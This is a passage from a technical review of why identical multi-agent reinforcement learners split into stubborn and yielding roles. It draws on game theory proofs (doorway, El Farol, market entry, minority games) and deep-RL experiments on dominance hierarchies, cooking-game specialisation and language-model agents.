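| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.10 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | about 0.01% |

So dispositions come in degrees. By Zheng and colleagues' thresholds, both agents have strong preferences below a temperature of about 0.31 and weak ones above about 0.48. Between those temperatures they are neither stubborn nor indecisive, but they still reliably differ from each other. The difference grows quickly as the temperature falls below the critical value. At 0.49, only 2% below it, one agent insists 62% of the time and the other 38%.

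This continuous onset depends on the game being symmetric. Kianercy and Galstyan find that when the two agents' rewards differ, the extra resting points usually appear abruptly, away from the existing one.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies potential games, in which a single function rises whenever any one agent improves its own reward. For the doorway, x + y − 2xy is such a function. It equals 1 when exactly one agent insists, 0 when both do the same thing every time, and ½ at the even state. The even state is therefore like a mountain pass between two peaks, and learning climbs towards one of them. Exploration adds a term for the randomness of each agent's choices, which is greatest in the middle. At a temperature of ½, this term has turned the pass into a summit. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in every potential game the smooth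 equations lead to resting points of this adjusted landscape.

### Games that reward matching

Suppose instead that two people walk towards each other on a path, and each can keep left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each gets 1. Otherwise they bump into each other and get 0. With x and y as the probabilities of keeping left, the gain from keeping left is 2y − 1, and

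x′ = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

Only the sign differs from the doorway case. Near the even state, the difference between the agents now shrinks at rate ½, and the sum of their deviations grows at rate ½. When one agent leans left, keeping left becomes more rewarding for the other, so both become stubborn in the same way.

Symmetry still breaks here, but between left and right instead of between the agents. Even when the agents share a policy (x = y), it moves away from ½ to always left or always right. Which side they settle on depends on chance, so two pairs trained separately may well adopt opposite conventions.

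Left and right are equally good in this example. In many matching games one option is better or safer, and the temperature affects which one the agents choose. Leonardos and Piliouras simulate a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters get 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting the stag gets 0 and the one hunting a hare gets 2. They start the agents near the stag outcome, raise exploration and then lower it to zero again. The agents switch to hunting hares and don't switch back, although the rewards never changed. The same thing happens if just one of the agents explores enough.

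At a high temperature, the partner's choice is close to a coin toss, so choosing the hare earns 1.75 on average and choosing the stag earns 1.5. Both agents therefore already prefer the hare by the time exploration falls. At the doorway, heating the agents above a temperature of ½ would erase their roles, and cooling them would make them settle into roles again at random.

### Where the smooth equations mislead

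In the smooth equations, two agents that start exactly at the even state stay there forever. Real agents leave it because each round gives them different experiences. Suppose both start with estimates of 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.25. If one insists and the other gives way in their first meeting, their estimates for those actions rise to 0.3 and 0.1. The first agent now insists 77% of the time and the second 40%. With a learning rate of 0.01, they insist 53% and 49% of the time. Even then, their probabilities of insisting differ by about 0.04 after one round, far more than the 0.001 in the worked example.

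Because chance has such a strong effect, an early lead doesn't guarantee that an agent will become the stubborn one. A few unlucky rounds can reverse the lead while it is small, but the smooth equations don't allow for such a reversal. They predict whether the agents will split more reliably than they predict which agent will become stubborn.

Averaging over runs hides the split, as averaging over agents does, because the average looks like the even state, which almost no run stays in. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) raise the same objection to replicator equations in general, since these describe population averages and smooth out individual paths. But in their experiments on four small games, including Chicken, simple learners approximately followed the smooth equations when their learning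 rates were small enough. Deep networks added further noise and drift.

Large learning steps cause a different problem. When two agents both insist too often, both should move back towards insisting half the time. If their steps are too large, they overshoot and both yield too often, then overshoot again and both insist too often. When each update uses the average reward and the temperature is 0.1, this happens once the learning rate exceeds one third.

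A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes an agent updates both estimates in every round, but a Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it took. Kianercy and Galstyan acknowledge this and let their agents sample both actions many times between updates. For ordinary Q-learners at the doorway, updating only one estimate per round halves the speed near the even state and leaves the critical temperature at ½, as long as later rewards don't count.

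When later rewards do count, the outcome itself can change. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate. At a temperature of 1, the smooth equations predict that within a few hundred rounds both agents will reach a state where each cooperates about 23% of the time. But in one run of actual Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.8, which started with cooperation rates of 90% and 70%, the agents almost always cooperated for about two million rounds. Then one of them almost always defected for a long time, and finally they began to oscillate and never stopped.

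The oscillation comes from outdated estimates. An agent that nearly always defects rarely updates its estimate for cooperating, so this estimate lags behind. When it catches up, the agent cooperates more often, which raises the other agent's rewards. The other agent's estimate for defecting rises first because it defects more often than it cooperates. That agent then defects almost always, and the two have swapped roles.

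Goll and colleagues also built a corrected model that accounts for the update frequencies. In that model, at this temperature, any initial difference between the agents, however small, leads to the cycle once the discount factor exceeds about 0.75. So a tiny difference can grow even in a game that doesn't reward acting differently. Neither agent keeps its role, though, so the result isn't a pair of dispositions. If the run had been stopped after a million rounds, both agents would have looked like reliable cooperators.

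The equations also cover only one situation. Agents that distinguish several situations, like those at the bar, have a separate contest in each. One contest can affect another, as it did for agents 39 and 71.

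## Do large groups of learners always split?

Some large groups of learners split, but in others the agents stay alike. At the doorway, each agent's lean strongly affects the other's rewards. One agent's lean hardly affects anyone else in a crowd, so it isn't obvious that a crowd will split too. Researchers have proved that large groups split for some games and learning rules, while for others the evidence comes from simulations.

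### A proof for the El Farol bar

Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that one kind of learner always splits at the El Farol bar. The rewards differ slightly from those in the 101-agent study. An agent that stays home gets a fixed reward S. An agent that goes gets a higher reward G if at most C agents are at the bar, and a lower reward B otherwise. All three rewards are positive, and the capacity C is less than the number of agents.

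The agents use a learning rule that Erev and Roth published in 1998. Whitehead explains it by giving each agent an urn of green and red balls. The agent draws a ball at random, goes to the bar if it is green and stays at home if it is red. It then puts the ball back and adds more balls of that colour, equal in number to the reward it received.

Suppose S is 2, G is 3 and B is 1, and an urn starts with ten balls of each colour. One good evening at the bar adds three green balls and raises the probability of going from 50% to 57%. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls of each colour, the same evening raises the probability only from 50% to 50.07%. These agents never forget anything, but they learn more and more slowly.

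According to the theorem, the agents converge with probability one to an equilibrium in which exactly C of them always go and the others never do. With 100 agents and a capacity of C = 60, there are about 10²⁸ such equilibria. The theorem doesn't give the probability of reaching any particular one, or the time it takes.

The first half of the proof relies on the bar being a potential game, like the doorway. With the rewards above, the function that rises with each agent's improvement goes up by 1 for each of the first 60 people at the bar and down by 1 for each person after that. If all 100 agents go with a probability of 60%, the average attendance is 60, but it is typically about four too high or too low on a given night, so the function averages only about 56. It can average 60 only if exactly 60 people go every night, which requires that nobody choose at random. Because learning increases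 this function on average, it can't cycle and must approach a state where the average change is zero.

The second half of the proof rules out those states that are mixed, with several agents still choosing at random. Near each mixed state, at least one kind of deviation grows, and the random draws keep producing small deviations, so the probability of settling there is zero. The proof also rules out states in which every agent is stubborn but the number of regulars is wrong. With 59 regulars, for example, an agent at home could gain by going.

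In this game no agent has to remain undecided. An agent gets 2 for staying home. When 60 agents are at the bar, each of them gets 3, but anyone who joined them would get 1, so every agent has a reason to keep its choice. Agent 71 in the 101-agent study had no reason to prefer either side, because it got 0 on both.

### The total settles before the agents do

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, prove a similar result for rewards that fall gradually as more agents enter a market. An agent that stays out gets v, and one that enters gets v + h(c − m), where m is the number of entrants, c is the market's capacity and h is how much each extra entrant reduces the reward.

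Let xᵢ be agent i's probability of entering, and X the sum of these probabilities over all agents, which is the expected number of entrants. An agent that enters always counts as one entrant itself, so its average gain from entering is

h [ c − 1 − (X − xᵢ) ] = h (c − 1 − X) + h xᵢ

The first term is the same for everyone. The second is larger for agents that enter more often, because an agent doesn't compete with itself. If ten agents always enter, each has nine rivals, while an agent that always stays out would face ten if it entered. This small advantage for agents that enter often causes the split.

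It also makes the split slow. Start near the even state, where all N agents enter with the same probability p, and use the replicator equation from the doorway example. If uᵢ is agent i's small deviation from p, U is the sum of all the deviations, and k = h p(1 − p), then

U′ = −(N − 1) k U

(uᵢ − uⱼ)′ = +k (uᵢ − uⱼ)

With two agents, an error in the total shrinks as fast as a difference between the agents grows, as in the doorway example. With 101 agents, the error shrinks 100 times as fast as a difference between two agents grows, because every agent helps to correct the total, while the difference grows only through those two agents' own small effects on the crowd. For urn learners, both processes also slow down as the urns fill.

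*The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting* (Perepelitsa, 2015) estimates that in large populations the total approaches capacity in roughly 1/(Nh) rounds and sorting becomes noticeable after roughly 1/(Nh²) rounds. With 100 agents and h = 0.001, that is about 10 rounds and 10,000 rounds. These are order-of-magnitude estimates from a heuristic derivation, which leaves out the regulars' advantage because it vanishes in the limit of many agents. In this derivation, agents sort because their random choices bring them different rewards, and their preferences gradually drift apart until most agents almost always or almost never enter.

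Anyone who watches only average attendance would therefore conclude too early that the agents have settled. In Arthur's original simulations, attendance hovered around the capacity of 60, but as Whitehead points out, those agents forecast attendance in different ways and didn't divide into regulars and non-regulars.

An observer could estimate how far the agents have sorted themselves from how much attendance fluctuates, without identifying individual agents. If agents choose independently, the variance of attendance is the sum of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over all agents, where xᵢ is agent i's probability of going. Stubborn agents add nothing to the variance because their xᵢ is 0 or 1. When 100 agents each go 60% of the time, attendance has a standard deviation of 4.9. If instead 55 always go, 35 never go and 10 toss coins, the average is still 60 but the standard deviation is only 1.6.

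Duffy and Hopkins prove that agents sort under both the urn rule and a learning rule in which agents also work out what they would have earned from the action they didn't take. Agents using the second rule keep some randomness, so they only get close to a full split, and only if the randomness is low enough.

Both proofs exclude most cases in which the capacity c is a whole number. In those cases, an agent that would be the c-th entrant earns v whether it enters or not, so an equilibrium can include one undecided agent. Duffy and Hopkins acknowledge that their results are much weaker when c is a whole number.

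### Do people sort?

Duffy and Hopkins also tested the prediction on 54 students at the University of Pittsburgh, in nine groups of six. Each group played 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 if only one student entered, and each additional entrant lowered every entrant's payoff by $2, down to $0.20 if all six entered. At the end, the experimenters paid each student for four randomly chosen rounds. In a sorted group, two students would always enter and four would always stay out.

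Students in three groups saw only their own payoffs and didn't know that other people were involved. Three other groups knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many people had entered. The last three also saw what each person had chosen.

| Information | Students who never switched in the last ten rounds | Fully sorted groups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 10 of 18 | 0 of 3 |
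| Number of entrants | 9 of 18 | 0 of 3 |
| Each person's choice | 16 of 18 | 2 of 3 |

One of the two sorted groups kept the same roles for the last 46 rounds and the other for the last 15. In the groups with less information, the students moved towards sorting only near the end, and about half of them were still switching.

Seeing individual choices had a strong effect, which is a problem for the theory because neither learning rule uses that information. Students who could see that someone always entered may have given up competing with that person sooner. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it suggests that people sort themselves partly by recognising one another's dispositions, which the learners in the proofs cannot do.

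The sorting was also incomplete, even when the number of entrants stayed constant. In the third group with full information, two students entered in every round from 61 to 70, but in rounds 63 and 70 one of them stayed out and a different student entered.

### Frozen agents in the classic minority game

The best-known theory of frozen agents comes from the minority game, but its agents don't start out identical. In *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, Challet and Marsili analyse a version in which each agent starts with two strategies. Each strategy is a table of actions filled in at random, separately for each agent. After each round, an agent adds a point to each strategy that would have picked the winning side and subtracts one from each that wouldn't. It then uses the strategy with the higher score.

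Some agents freeze, meaning they use only one strategy forever, when the number of possible histories of winning sides divided by the number of agents is above a critical ratio of about 0.34. Below that ratio, all agents keep using both strategies. For 101 agents, a memory of five rounds gives 32 histories and a ratio of 0.32, while six rounds gives 64 histories and a ratio of 0.63. One extra round of memory can therefore determine whether any agents freeze, although the boundary is sharp only in very large populations.

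Challet and Marsili call this a phase transition, the physicists' term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. In his introductory guide to the minority game (2004), Esteban Moro reports that most agents are frozen just above the critical ratio. The share of frozen agents falls as the ratio increases, and with very many histories the agents choose almost at random.

The randomly filled tables cause the freezing. After about half of all histories, an agent's two strategies prescribe the same action, so it has no choice. These forced actions rarely balance exactly, which makes one side more likely to win after a particular history. If one of an agent's strategies fits these biases better than the other, that strategy keeps gaining points. But when there are many agents for each history, the agents that have a choice cancel the biases completely, and neither strategy keeps a lead.

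Using a strategy also makes it slightly less successful, because the agent adds to the crowd on its own side. An agent freezes only if its better strategy stays ahead even while the agent uses it. Otherwise, each of its two strategies looks better when the agent isn't using it, and the agent never freezes.

These results therefore explain how agents with different strategies come to behave differently, but not how identical agents become different. If two agents had the same pair of strategies, their scores for each strategy would always match, because agents score all their strategies from the public result, whether or not they used them. The two agents could act differently only when their strategies tied and each tossed a coin, and the coin toss wouldn't make their scores differ. The "symmetry breaking" in Challet and Marsili's title refers to the two sides, one of which becomes more likely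 to win after a given history.

### Counting one's own effect on the crowd

A small change to the scoring has a large effect on the outcome. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina compare agents that ignore their own effect on the crowd with agents that account for it. In their version of the minority game, each agent on the smaller side gains points equal to the difference in size between the two sides, and each agent on the larger side loses that many.

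Suppose 50 other agents go to the bar and 50 stay at home. The last agent goes, so the bar has 51 agents against 50 at home, and the agent loses one point. If it ignores its own effect, it concludes that staying at home would have earned it a point. In fact, it would have made home the larger side and lost a point there too. The same mistake inflates the score of the action it didn't take by two points in every round, whatever the others do.

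Marsili and colleagues find that agents that correct this mistake reach a Nash equilibrium in which each uses a single strategy. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their initial scores. The evidence is an approximate derivation, supported by simulations.

Agents that don't make the correction reach no such equilibrium. Below the critical ratio, they can do worse than agents that choose at random if they learn fast. Each time a history recurs, most of them switch as a herd to the action they didn't take last time, because it looked better. If they learn slowly enough, their choices even out and the herding disappears, but they still don't all freeze.

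Counting an agent's own effect on the total can matter even in a crowd of thousands, where that effect is tiny. When the crowd is nearly balanced, the advantage of either side is also tiny, and the agent's effect can be just as large. The same effect gives regulars their advantage in the market-entry equation.

The correction also lets two agents with the same strategies diverge. If they act differently in some round, for example because each chooses partly at random, the correction gives the action each agent took a two-point boost relative to the alternative. Their scores then move apart, and each agent becomes more likely to repeat its own choice.

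Learners like those at the bar or with the urns need no explicit correction because they learn only from rewards they actually received, which already include their own effect on the crowd.

### Splitting in a population too large to influence

*Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning* (Nicole and Sollich, 2018) shows that an infinitely large population can still split if its members forget. The regulars' advantage therefore cannot be the only cause of splitting, because splitting would then disappear in a population that large. The traders in the study repeatedly choose between two markets. Half mostly buy and half mostly sell, but within each half the traders are identical.

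Like the Q-learners, a trader keeps an estimate for each market, updates the estimate for the market it just visited, and chooses with a softmax rule. It doesn't see the profit at the other market, so it shrinks that estimate towards zero at an adjustable rate. The market it visits less often therefore looks worse, and the trader visits it even less.

A Nash equilibrium doesn't determine how the traders divide. If both markets are equally profitable, nobody gains by switching, whether every trader visits the first market 42% of the time or 42% of them always go there. The rate of forgetting selects among these possibilities. When traders have long memories and choose fairly decisively, Nicole and Sollich find three outcomes:

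- With very little forgetting, all traders in the same half mix between the markets in the same way.
- With more forgetting, they divide into two groups, each loyal to one market.
- In a narrow range between these, one group is loyal to a market and the other keeps mixing.

The average barely changes across the three outcomes. In one example it stays close to 42%, so someone who saw only the total would again miss the split. The more decisively traders choose, the less forgetting it takes to divide them. If they choose randomly enough, they stay alike even with strong forgetting.

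The outcome with one loyal group and one mixing group would correspond to a population of stubborn and indecisive agents, but it may not last. In simulations, the population stayed near that state for a time that depended on the number of traders, then moved to a full split. The theory predicts that the state is permanent only for infinitely many traders with infinitely long memories.

Splits can also be temporary. In a simulation with 20,000 traders and very little forgetting, the traders divided after about 2,000 rounds and later became alike again. A researcher who stopped the simulation while the traders were divided could have mistaken the split for a permanent one.

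### Where the proofs stop

The evidence for sorting depends on the game, the learning rule and what the agents remember:

| Setting | Long-run outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bar with a fixed reward for staying at home, urn learners (Whitehead) | Every agent settles | Proof |
| Market entry, capacity not a whole number (Duffy and Hopkins) | Every agent settles, or nearly does | Proof |
| Large population that meets in random pairs to play an anti-coordination game (Whitehead) | Every agent settles | Partial theory and simulations |
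| Minority game, agents count their own effect (Marsili and colleagues) | Every agent settles on one of its random strategies | Approximate theory and simulations |
| Minority game, agents ignore their own effect, few histories per agent (Challet and Marsili) | No agent freezes | Approximate theory and simulations |
| Very large trading population, little forgetting (Nicole and Sollich) | Identical traders stay alike | Approximate theory and simulations |

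Neither proof covers the 101 Q-learners at the bar. Their learning rate stays constant, so a run of bad luck can still change an agent's preferences after a million rounds, whereas an urn learner's preferences become harder to change over time. The Q-learners also respond to the previous attendance and give weight to future rewards, while the agents in the proofs do neither.

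## Do agents with deep neural networks split in the same way?

Agents with deep neural networks can split much as agents with tables do, but the direct evidence is limited. Most experiments involve only two to seven agents, and few researchers report how often a split occurs when they repeat training with new seeds.

When an agent uses a deep network, correcting its behaviour in one situation can also change what it does in others, because the network computes its output for every situation from the same weights. An agent with a table corrects one entry at a time, so its behaviour in other situations stays the same.

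### Two agents crossing paths

Reddi and Vinnicombe placed two agents at the edges of a 64 × 64 grid, and each had to reach the opposite edge. In one version the agents started face to face, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that computes value estimates instead of looking them up in a table. The network's input was a set of images showing the agent's own position, the other agent's position and the target edge.

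An agent earned a reward only when it reached its target edge. It paid a large penalty for colliding or for leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every time step on the way. Reddi and Vinnicombe write r_s for the total an agent gets by going straight without a collision, r_a for the total when it avoids the other agent, and r_d for the total after a collision:

r_s > r_a > r_d

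In both versions, one agent learned to go straight to its target. The other learned to step aside when the two met head-on, and to wait when their paths crossed at right angles.

Reddi and Vinnicombe call this surprising at first, because one might expect both agents to make the same small detour. But if the other agent always makes a detour, going straight earns r_s instead of r_a. Suppose r_s is 1, r_a is 0.9 and r_d is −1. Going straight then earns more on average if the other agent goes straight less than 5% of the time. So in the even state, where neither agent can gain by changing, both nearly always make the detour. As at the doorway, a small difference between the agents can then grow.

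According to Reddi and Vinnicombe, the agent that finds the reward first becomes the one that goes straight. The only reward is at the far edge, so an agent that gets there by chance can start refining its route while the other is still searching. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports the same kind of split for two simple learners in Chicken, but attributes the roles to small differences in the initial parameters. Training many pairs from the same starting weights, with different exploratory choices, would help show whether the roles come from experience or from the starting weights, but Reddi and Vinnicombe report no such test.

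The paper also doesn't report the number of runs or include a table of scores, so its experiment shows that two deep Q-networks can split, but not how often they do. The two-strategy game is a simplification too, since the agents choose a move at every time step rather than once per crossing.

### When both agents want the same thing

In Rachum and colleagues' Stubborn environment, two agents get nothing until they agree on one of two prizes, which have random values between 0 and 10. Each agent sees the other's past moves and its own imprecise estimates of both values. Once they agree, both receive the true value of the chosen prize, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Two new prizes then appear.

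The measure of stubbornness, written ζ(n, d), is the probability that an agent repeats its choice after n turns of disagreement when it rates that choice d points higher.

Rachum and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train two agents with separate networks. PPO is a standard method that adjusts a network's action probabilities directly and limits the size of each adjustment. They calculated ζ for zero to four turns of disagreement. Even when an agent rated its own choice five points higher, it was more likely to yield the longer its partner had insisted.

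Yielding makes sense here because a partner that keeps insisting has probably seen a large difference in favour of the other prize. An agent can therefore insist in one dispute and yield in the next, depending on its estimates. Rachum and colleagues report ζ only as an average and don't compare the two agents, so they don't show that one stays more stubborn than the other.

Rachum and colleagues had hoped for lasting roles in an earlier version, where one agent's estimates were more accurate than the other's. If both agents knew which one was better informed, they would both benefit from a convention that the less informed one always yields. Rachum and colleagues also tried changing the accuracies at random in each episode and telling each agent only its own accuracy, so that agents could signal good information by insisting. The convention didn't arise in these trials.

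One possible reason is a rule for simultaneous changes of mind. If both agents switch at once, the program picks one of the prizes at random and gives it to both. Two agents that both yield still get something, so they have less need for a fixed leader, if the earlier version had the same rule.

### A pecking order among six agents

The largest set of repeated runs is in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), by Rachum, Nakar and colleagues. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents on a version of Chicken. In each episode, every agent plays one round against a randomly assigned opponent. It sees only the opponent's ID number, then plays hawk or dove. Each agent has its own network and learns by PPO.

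A hawk that meets a dove gets 5, and the dove gets −2. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each. By the same calculation as at the doorway, the gain from playing hawk over dove is 5 − 13y, where y is the opponent's probability of playing hawk. In the even state, both agents therefore play hawk 38% of the time and average about −0.8 each. If they split instead, one gets 5 and the other gets −2.

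Rachum and colleagues measure aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which an agent plays hawk. For each pair, they count only the rounds the two agents played against each other. If one agent's aggressiveness is more than 0.55 higher than the other's, they call that agent dominant and the other subordinate. The relationships of all 15 pairs together form a dominance hierarchy, the term biologists use for the pecking order among hens.

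Rachum and colleagues report that all 300 populations converged to a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, an agent can be stubborn towards every opponent and still look undecided overall. For example, an agent that always plays hawk against three opponents and dove against the other two plays hawk in about 60% of its rounds. Overall, it would switch moves almost as often as a coin toss would, as agent 39 did at the bar.

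The agents' positions seem to be a matter of chance. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and none appeared more than three times. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways. If all were equally likely, 300 populations would produce about 245 different rankings on average.

But the shape of the hierarchies is far from random. A hierarchy can contain a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. With 15 pairs there are 32,768 possible hierarchies, and only the 720 that rank the agents from top to bottom have no cycles. If each pair settled its contest independently, about seven of the 300 populations would be free of cycles. But only 17 of the 248 observed hierarchies contained a cycle, so at least 231 populations had none.

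Something must therefore link an agent's contests with different opponents, plausibly the shared weights of its network. An agent with a table would have a separate row for each opponent. A win against agent 2 would change only the row for agent 2, so the 15 contests would be independent. In a network, the same win can also make the agent more likely to play hawk against agent 4. An agent that is lucky early on could then become generally more likely to play hawk and end up near the top.

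Biologists have found a similar pattern in animals, where winning one fight makes an individual more likely to win the next. Rachum and colleagues mention this effect but don't test whether shared weights produce it in their agents. A simple check would be to run the same game with agents that use tables instead of networks. If the explanation is right, deep networks let dispositions spread from one situation to another, which table-based models don't.

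The agents also need to recognise one another. In a further experiment, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a fixed share of episodes, and trained ten populations at each of eleven noise levels. The less reliable the numbers were, the smaller the difference in aggressiveness within pairs. This doesn't rule out that agents that can't tell their opponents apart could still divide into hawks and doves towards everyone, as in Whitehead's simulations of random pairs. The average difference within pairs would then also be smaller, because some pairs would consist of two hawks or two doves.

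### How newcomers learn the order

A hierarchy can outlast most of the agents that formed it. Rachum and colleagues replaced some agents in a trained population with untrained ones, giving each newcomer the number of the agent it replaced. They then trained the newcomers and checked how many of the relationships among them matched the original ones. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

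An experienced agent recognises others only by their number, so it treats a newcomer as it treated the agent that previously had that number. If it used to dominate that agent, it plays hawk against the newcomer. The newcomer then gets −10 for playing hawk and −2 for playing dove, so it learns to play dove.

This enforcement covers only meetings between an experienced agent and a newcomer, but the 80% refers to relationships among the newcomers. If the newcomers kept a separate table row for each opponent, they would learn nothing about one another from meeting experienced agents. Here too, the result suggests that what a network learns from one opponent affects how it responds to others.

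A simple calculation supports this. Suppose each newcomer's general lean depends only on how many of the two experienced agents yield to it. Suppose also that, of two newcomers, the one with the higher number becomes dominant, with ties settled at random. For an original hierarchy without cycles, the median result would be five correct relationships out of six, or 83%, close to the 80% that Rachum and colleagues found.

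Hierarchies are less stable when agents learn fast. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held a position for a while and then moved to another.

Rachum and colleagues also compare their agents with mice. In groups of 12 mice and populations of 12 agents, the top and bottom positions were the least likely to be part of a cycle. But they chose the agents' learning rate to maximize the similarity, so the match is only weak evidence that the two kinds of hierarchy arise in the same way.

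### Counting splits in cooperative tasks

Larger studies exist for tasks in which agents share a reward. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents in 3,200 versions of Overcooked, a simplified cooking game in which two cooks deliver soups together. Both cooks can make whole soups, or one can fetch ingredients while the other serves.

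To measure specialisation, they compared how often each cook performed tasks such as picking up onions or serving soup. The score is 0 if both cooks divide their actions among the tasks in the same way, and 1 if they share no tasks. About 75% of the pairs scored at least 0.5, and 49% scored above 0.9. Another 22% scored below 0.1, so most pairs were close to one extreme or the other. In a second experiment with kitchens of equal size, 81 pairs counted as specialists and 59 as generalists.

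These figures don't show how often a given kitchen produces a split, because Mieczkowski and colleagues measured specialisation only in the highest-scoring pair for each kitchen. They trained five pairs per kitchen in the first experiment and ten in the second, each with a different seed. If 30% of pairs in every kitchen specialised and those pairs always scored higher than the rest, 83% of kitchens would count as specialist with five seeds.

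Agents may also split when the reward doesn't favour it. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that pairs specialised more as the number of possible situations grew, even when generalists would in theory have been more efficient. They suggest that specialising is easier to learn because each agent has fewer tasks to master.

Whether different roles can raise a team's reward depends on how that reward is calculated. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) analyses agents that divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to spend on two goals. The score for a goal is the larger of the two efforts, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents divide their effort equally, the reward is ½. If each puts all its effort into a different goal, the reward is 1. But if the score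 for a goal is the average effort, the reward is ½ in both cases, so identical agents do as well as specialists.

Amir and colleagues prove general conditions of this kind and find that trained networks match them, including in simulated games of tag and football. Their proofs compare the best team of identical agents with the best team of different agents, so they show when a split would benefit the team, but not whether learning will produce one.

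### Seven language models at a river

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) reports a split among much larger networks. Seven agents shared one language model with fixed weights, and each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. They played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. All seven learned from the same reward, the total number of apples the team ate.

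Three agents became eaters and ate 57 to 60 apples each. Three others cleaned the river and ate nothing, and the last hardly moved. When all seven agents shared a single adapter, they tended to all clean or all eat, so the best version of that team averaged only 0.1 apples per episode.

Separate weights alone didn't make the agents split. In the version where they split, the agents chose from a menu of currently possible actions. When they wrote their own commands instead, all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from one episode to the next. Mao and Perrault think the menu helped because it let each adapter settle on its own set of actions.

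In one Overcooked kitchen, the same method produced one agent that spent about 69% of its choices on loading onions and also did the later steps, and another that waited in 72% of its choices. Yet the second agent could cook, since it delivered two soups when Mao and Perrault ran it alone. The team's reward was high, so nobody could have told from the reward alone that one agent was mostly idle.

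Mao and Perrault trained each combination of game and model with five seeds, but they acknowledge that they checked which agent took which role for only one seed. They say that the adapters' initial weights determine which role each agent drifts towards. However, they report no experiment that separates the effect of the initial weights from that of the random choices during training, so the cause is as uncertain here as it is for the two agents on the grid.

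Network size may affect how soon a split appears. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) describes groups of image-processing networks that learn to request help from one another. Groups of four specialised earlier when their networks were larger. Groups of six and eight also specialised, but larger groups took longer, partly because each network got less training. These networks don't learn from rewards, so the results may not hold for the agents described here.

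### Networks that don't split

Agents that share one network can fail at tasks that require them to act differently. In the XOR game, agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) points out that agents with one shared, deterministic policy always choose the same action in this game and earn nothing. They could choose different actions only if they received different inputs or chose randomly.

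Amir and colleagues find that the advantage of separate policies disappears when agents observe more of their surroundings, because agents with identical networks can then act differently based on what each observes. For instance, two identical agents might each go to the goal nearest to them. They would swap goals if they swapped places, so this isn't a difference in disposition.

Robots that meet at a bottleneck may not see enough of a difference between their situations to settle which goes first. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) tests simulated robots that approach a 1.5-metre doorway from both sides, with symmetric starting points and goals. When the robots relied only on a learned navigation policy, they got stuck in front of the door, each side yielding to the other.

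Even agents with separate networks can keep their differences without enlarging them. In *Multi-Choice Minority Game*, Ein-Dor, Metzler and colleagues study players that each have a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights. The players start with different weights. In each round they all receive the same random input and adjust their weights according to that input and the winning side. On average they all win equally often, and the population doesn't divide into winners and losers.

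This is because the learning rule adds the same correction to every player's weights after each round. The correction depends only on public information, not on the player's own choice or reward, so the difference between any two players' weights never changes. With a small learning rate, the group still coordinates better than chance, because the players' initial differences spread them across the sides. In the two-sided game, the volatility can fall from 0.25 to about 0.09, compared with 0.0025 for the 101 Q-learners at the bar, which do split.

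## Can one predict how many agents will be stubborn, and which ones?

The number of agents in each role is often predictable, because many games allow only a few stable mixes. In Whitehead's bar game, the number of regulars always ends up equal to the bar's capacity. In a six-agent pecking order without cycles, exactly one agent plays hawk against all the others and exactly one plays dove against all the others.

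The mix also depends on the learning settings. At a suitable temperature, the 101 Q-learners divide into 50, 50 and 1, but at a temperature of 0.00001 only about 30% of groups reach this split. Predicting the mix therefore requires knowing the game and the settings, but nothing about any individual agent.

Predicting which agent gets which role is much harder, and it is impossible if the agents start exactly alike. Suppose a sequence of random draws makes agent 71 the undecided one. Swapping the draws of agents 71 and 12 gives an equally likely sequence that makes agent 12 the undecided one. Each agent therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of that role.

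Someone who knows the random seed can run the program once, note which agents become stubborn, and get the same ones by running it again with that seed. This replays the outcome rather than predicting it, and it works only if the program controls every source of randomness. For *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) built such a program, and five runs gave identical results. When they let only the graphics processor's rounding errors vary, the five runs diverged.

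### Where the first difference comes from

If the agents start with different weights, the symmetry argument no longer applies. It might then be possible to predict from the initial weights which agents will be stubborn, depending on how much those weights ("nature") determine the outcome compared with the stream of experience ("nurture"). The clearest way to find out is to fix one and vary the other. The experiments described here did this with networks that learned alone, so they provide only indirect evidence about groups.

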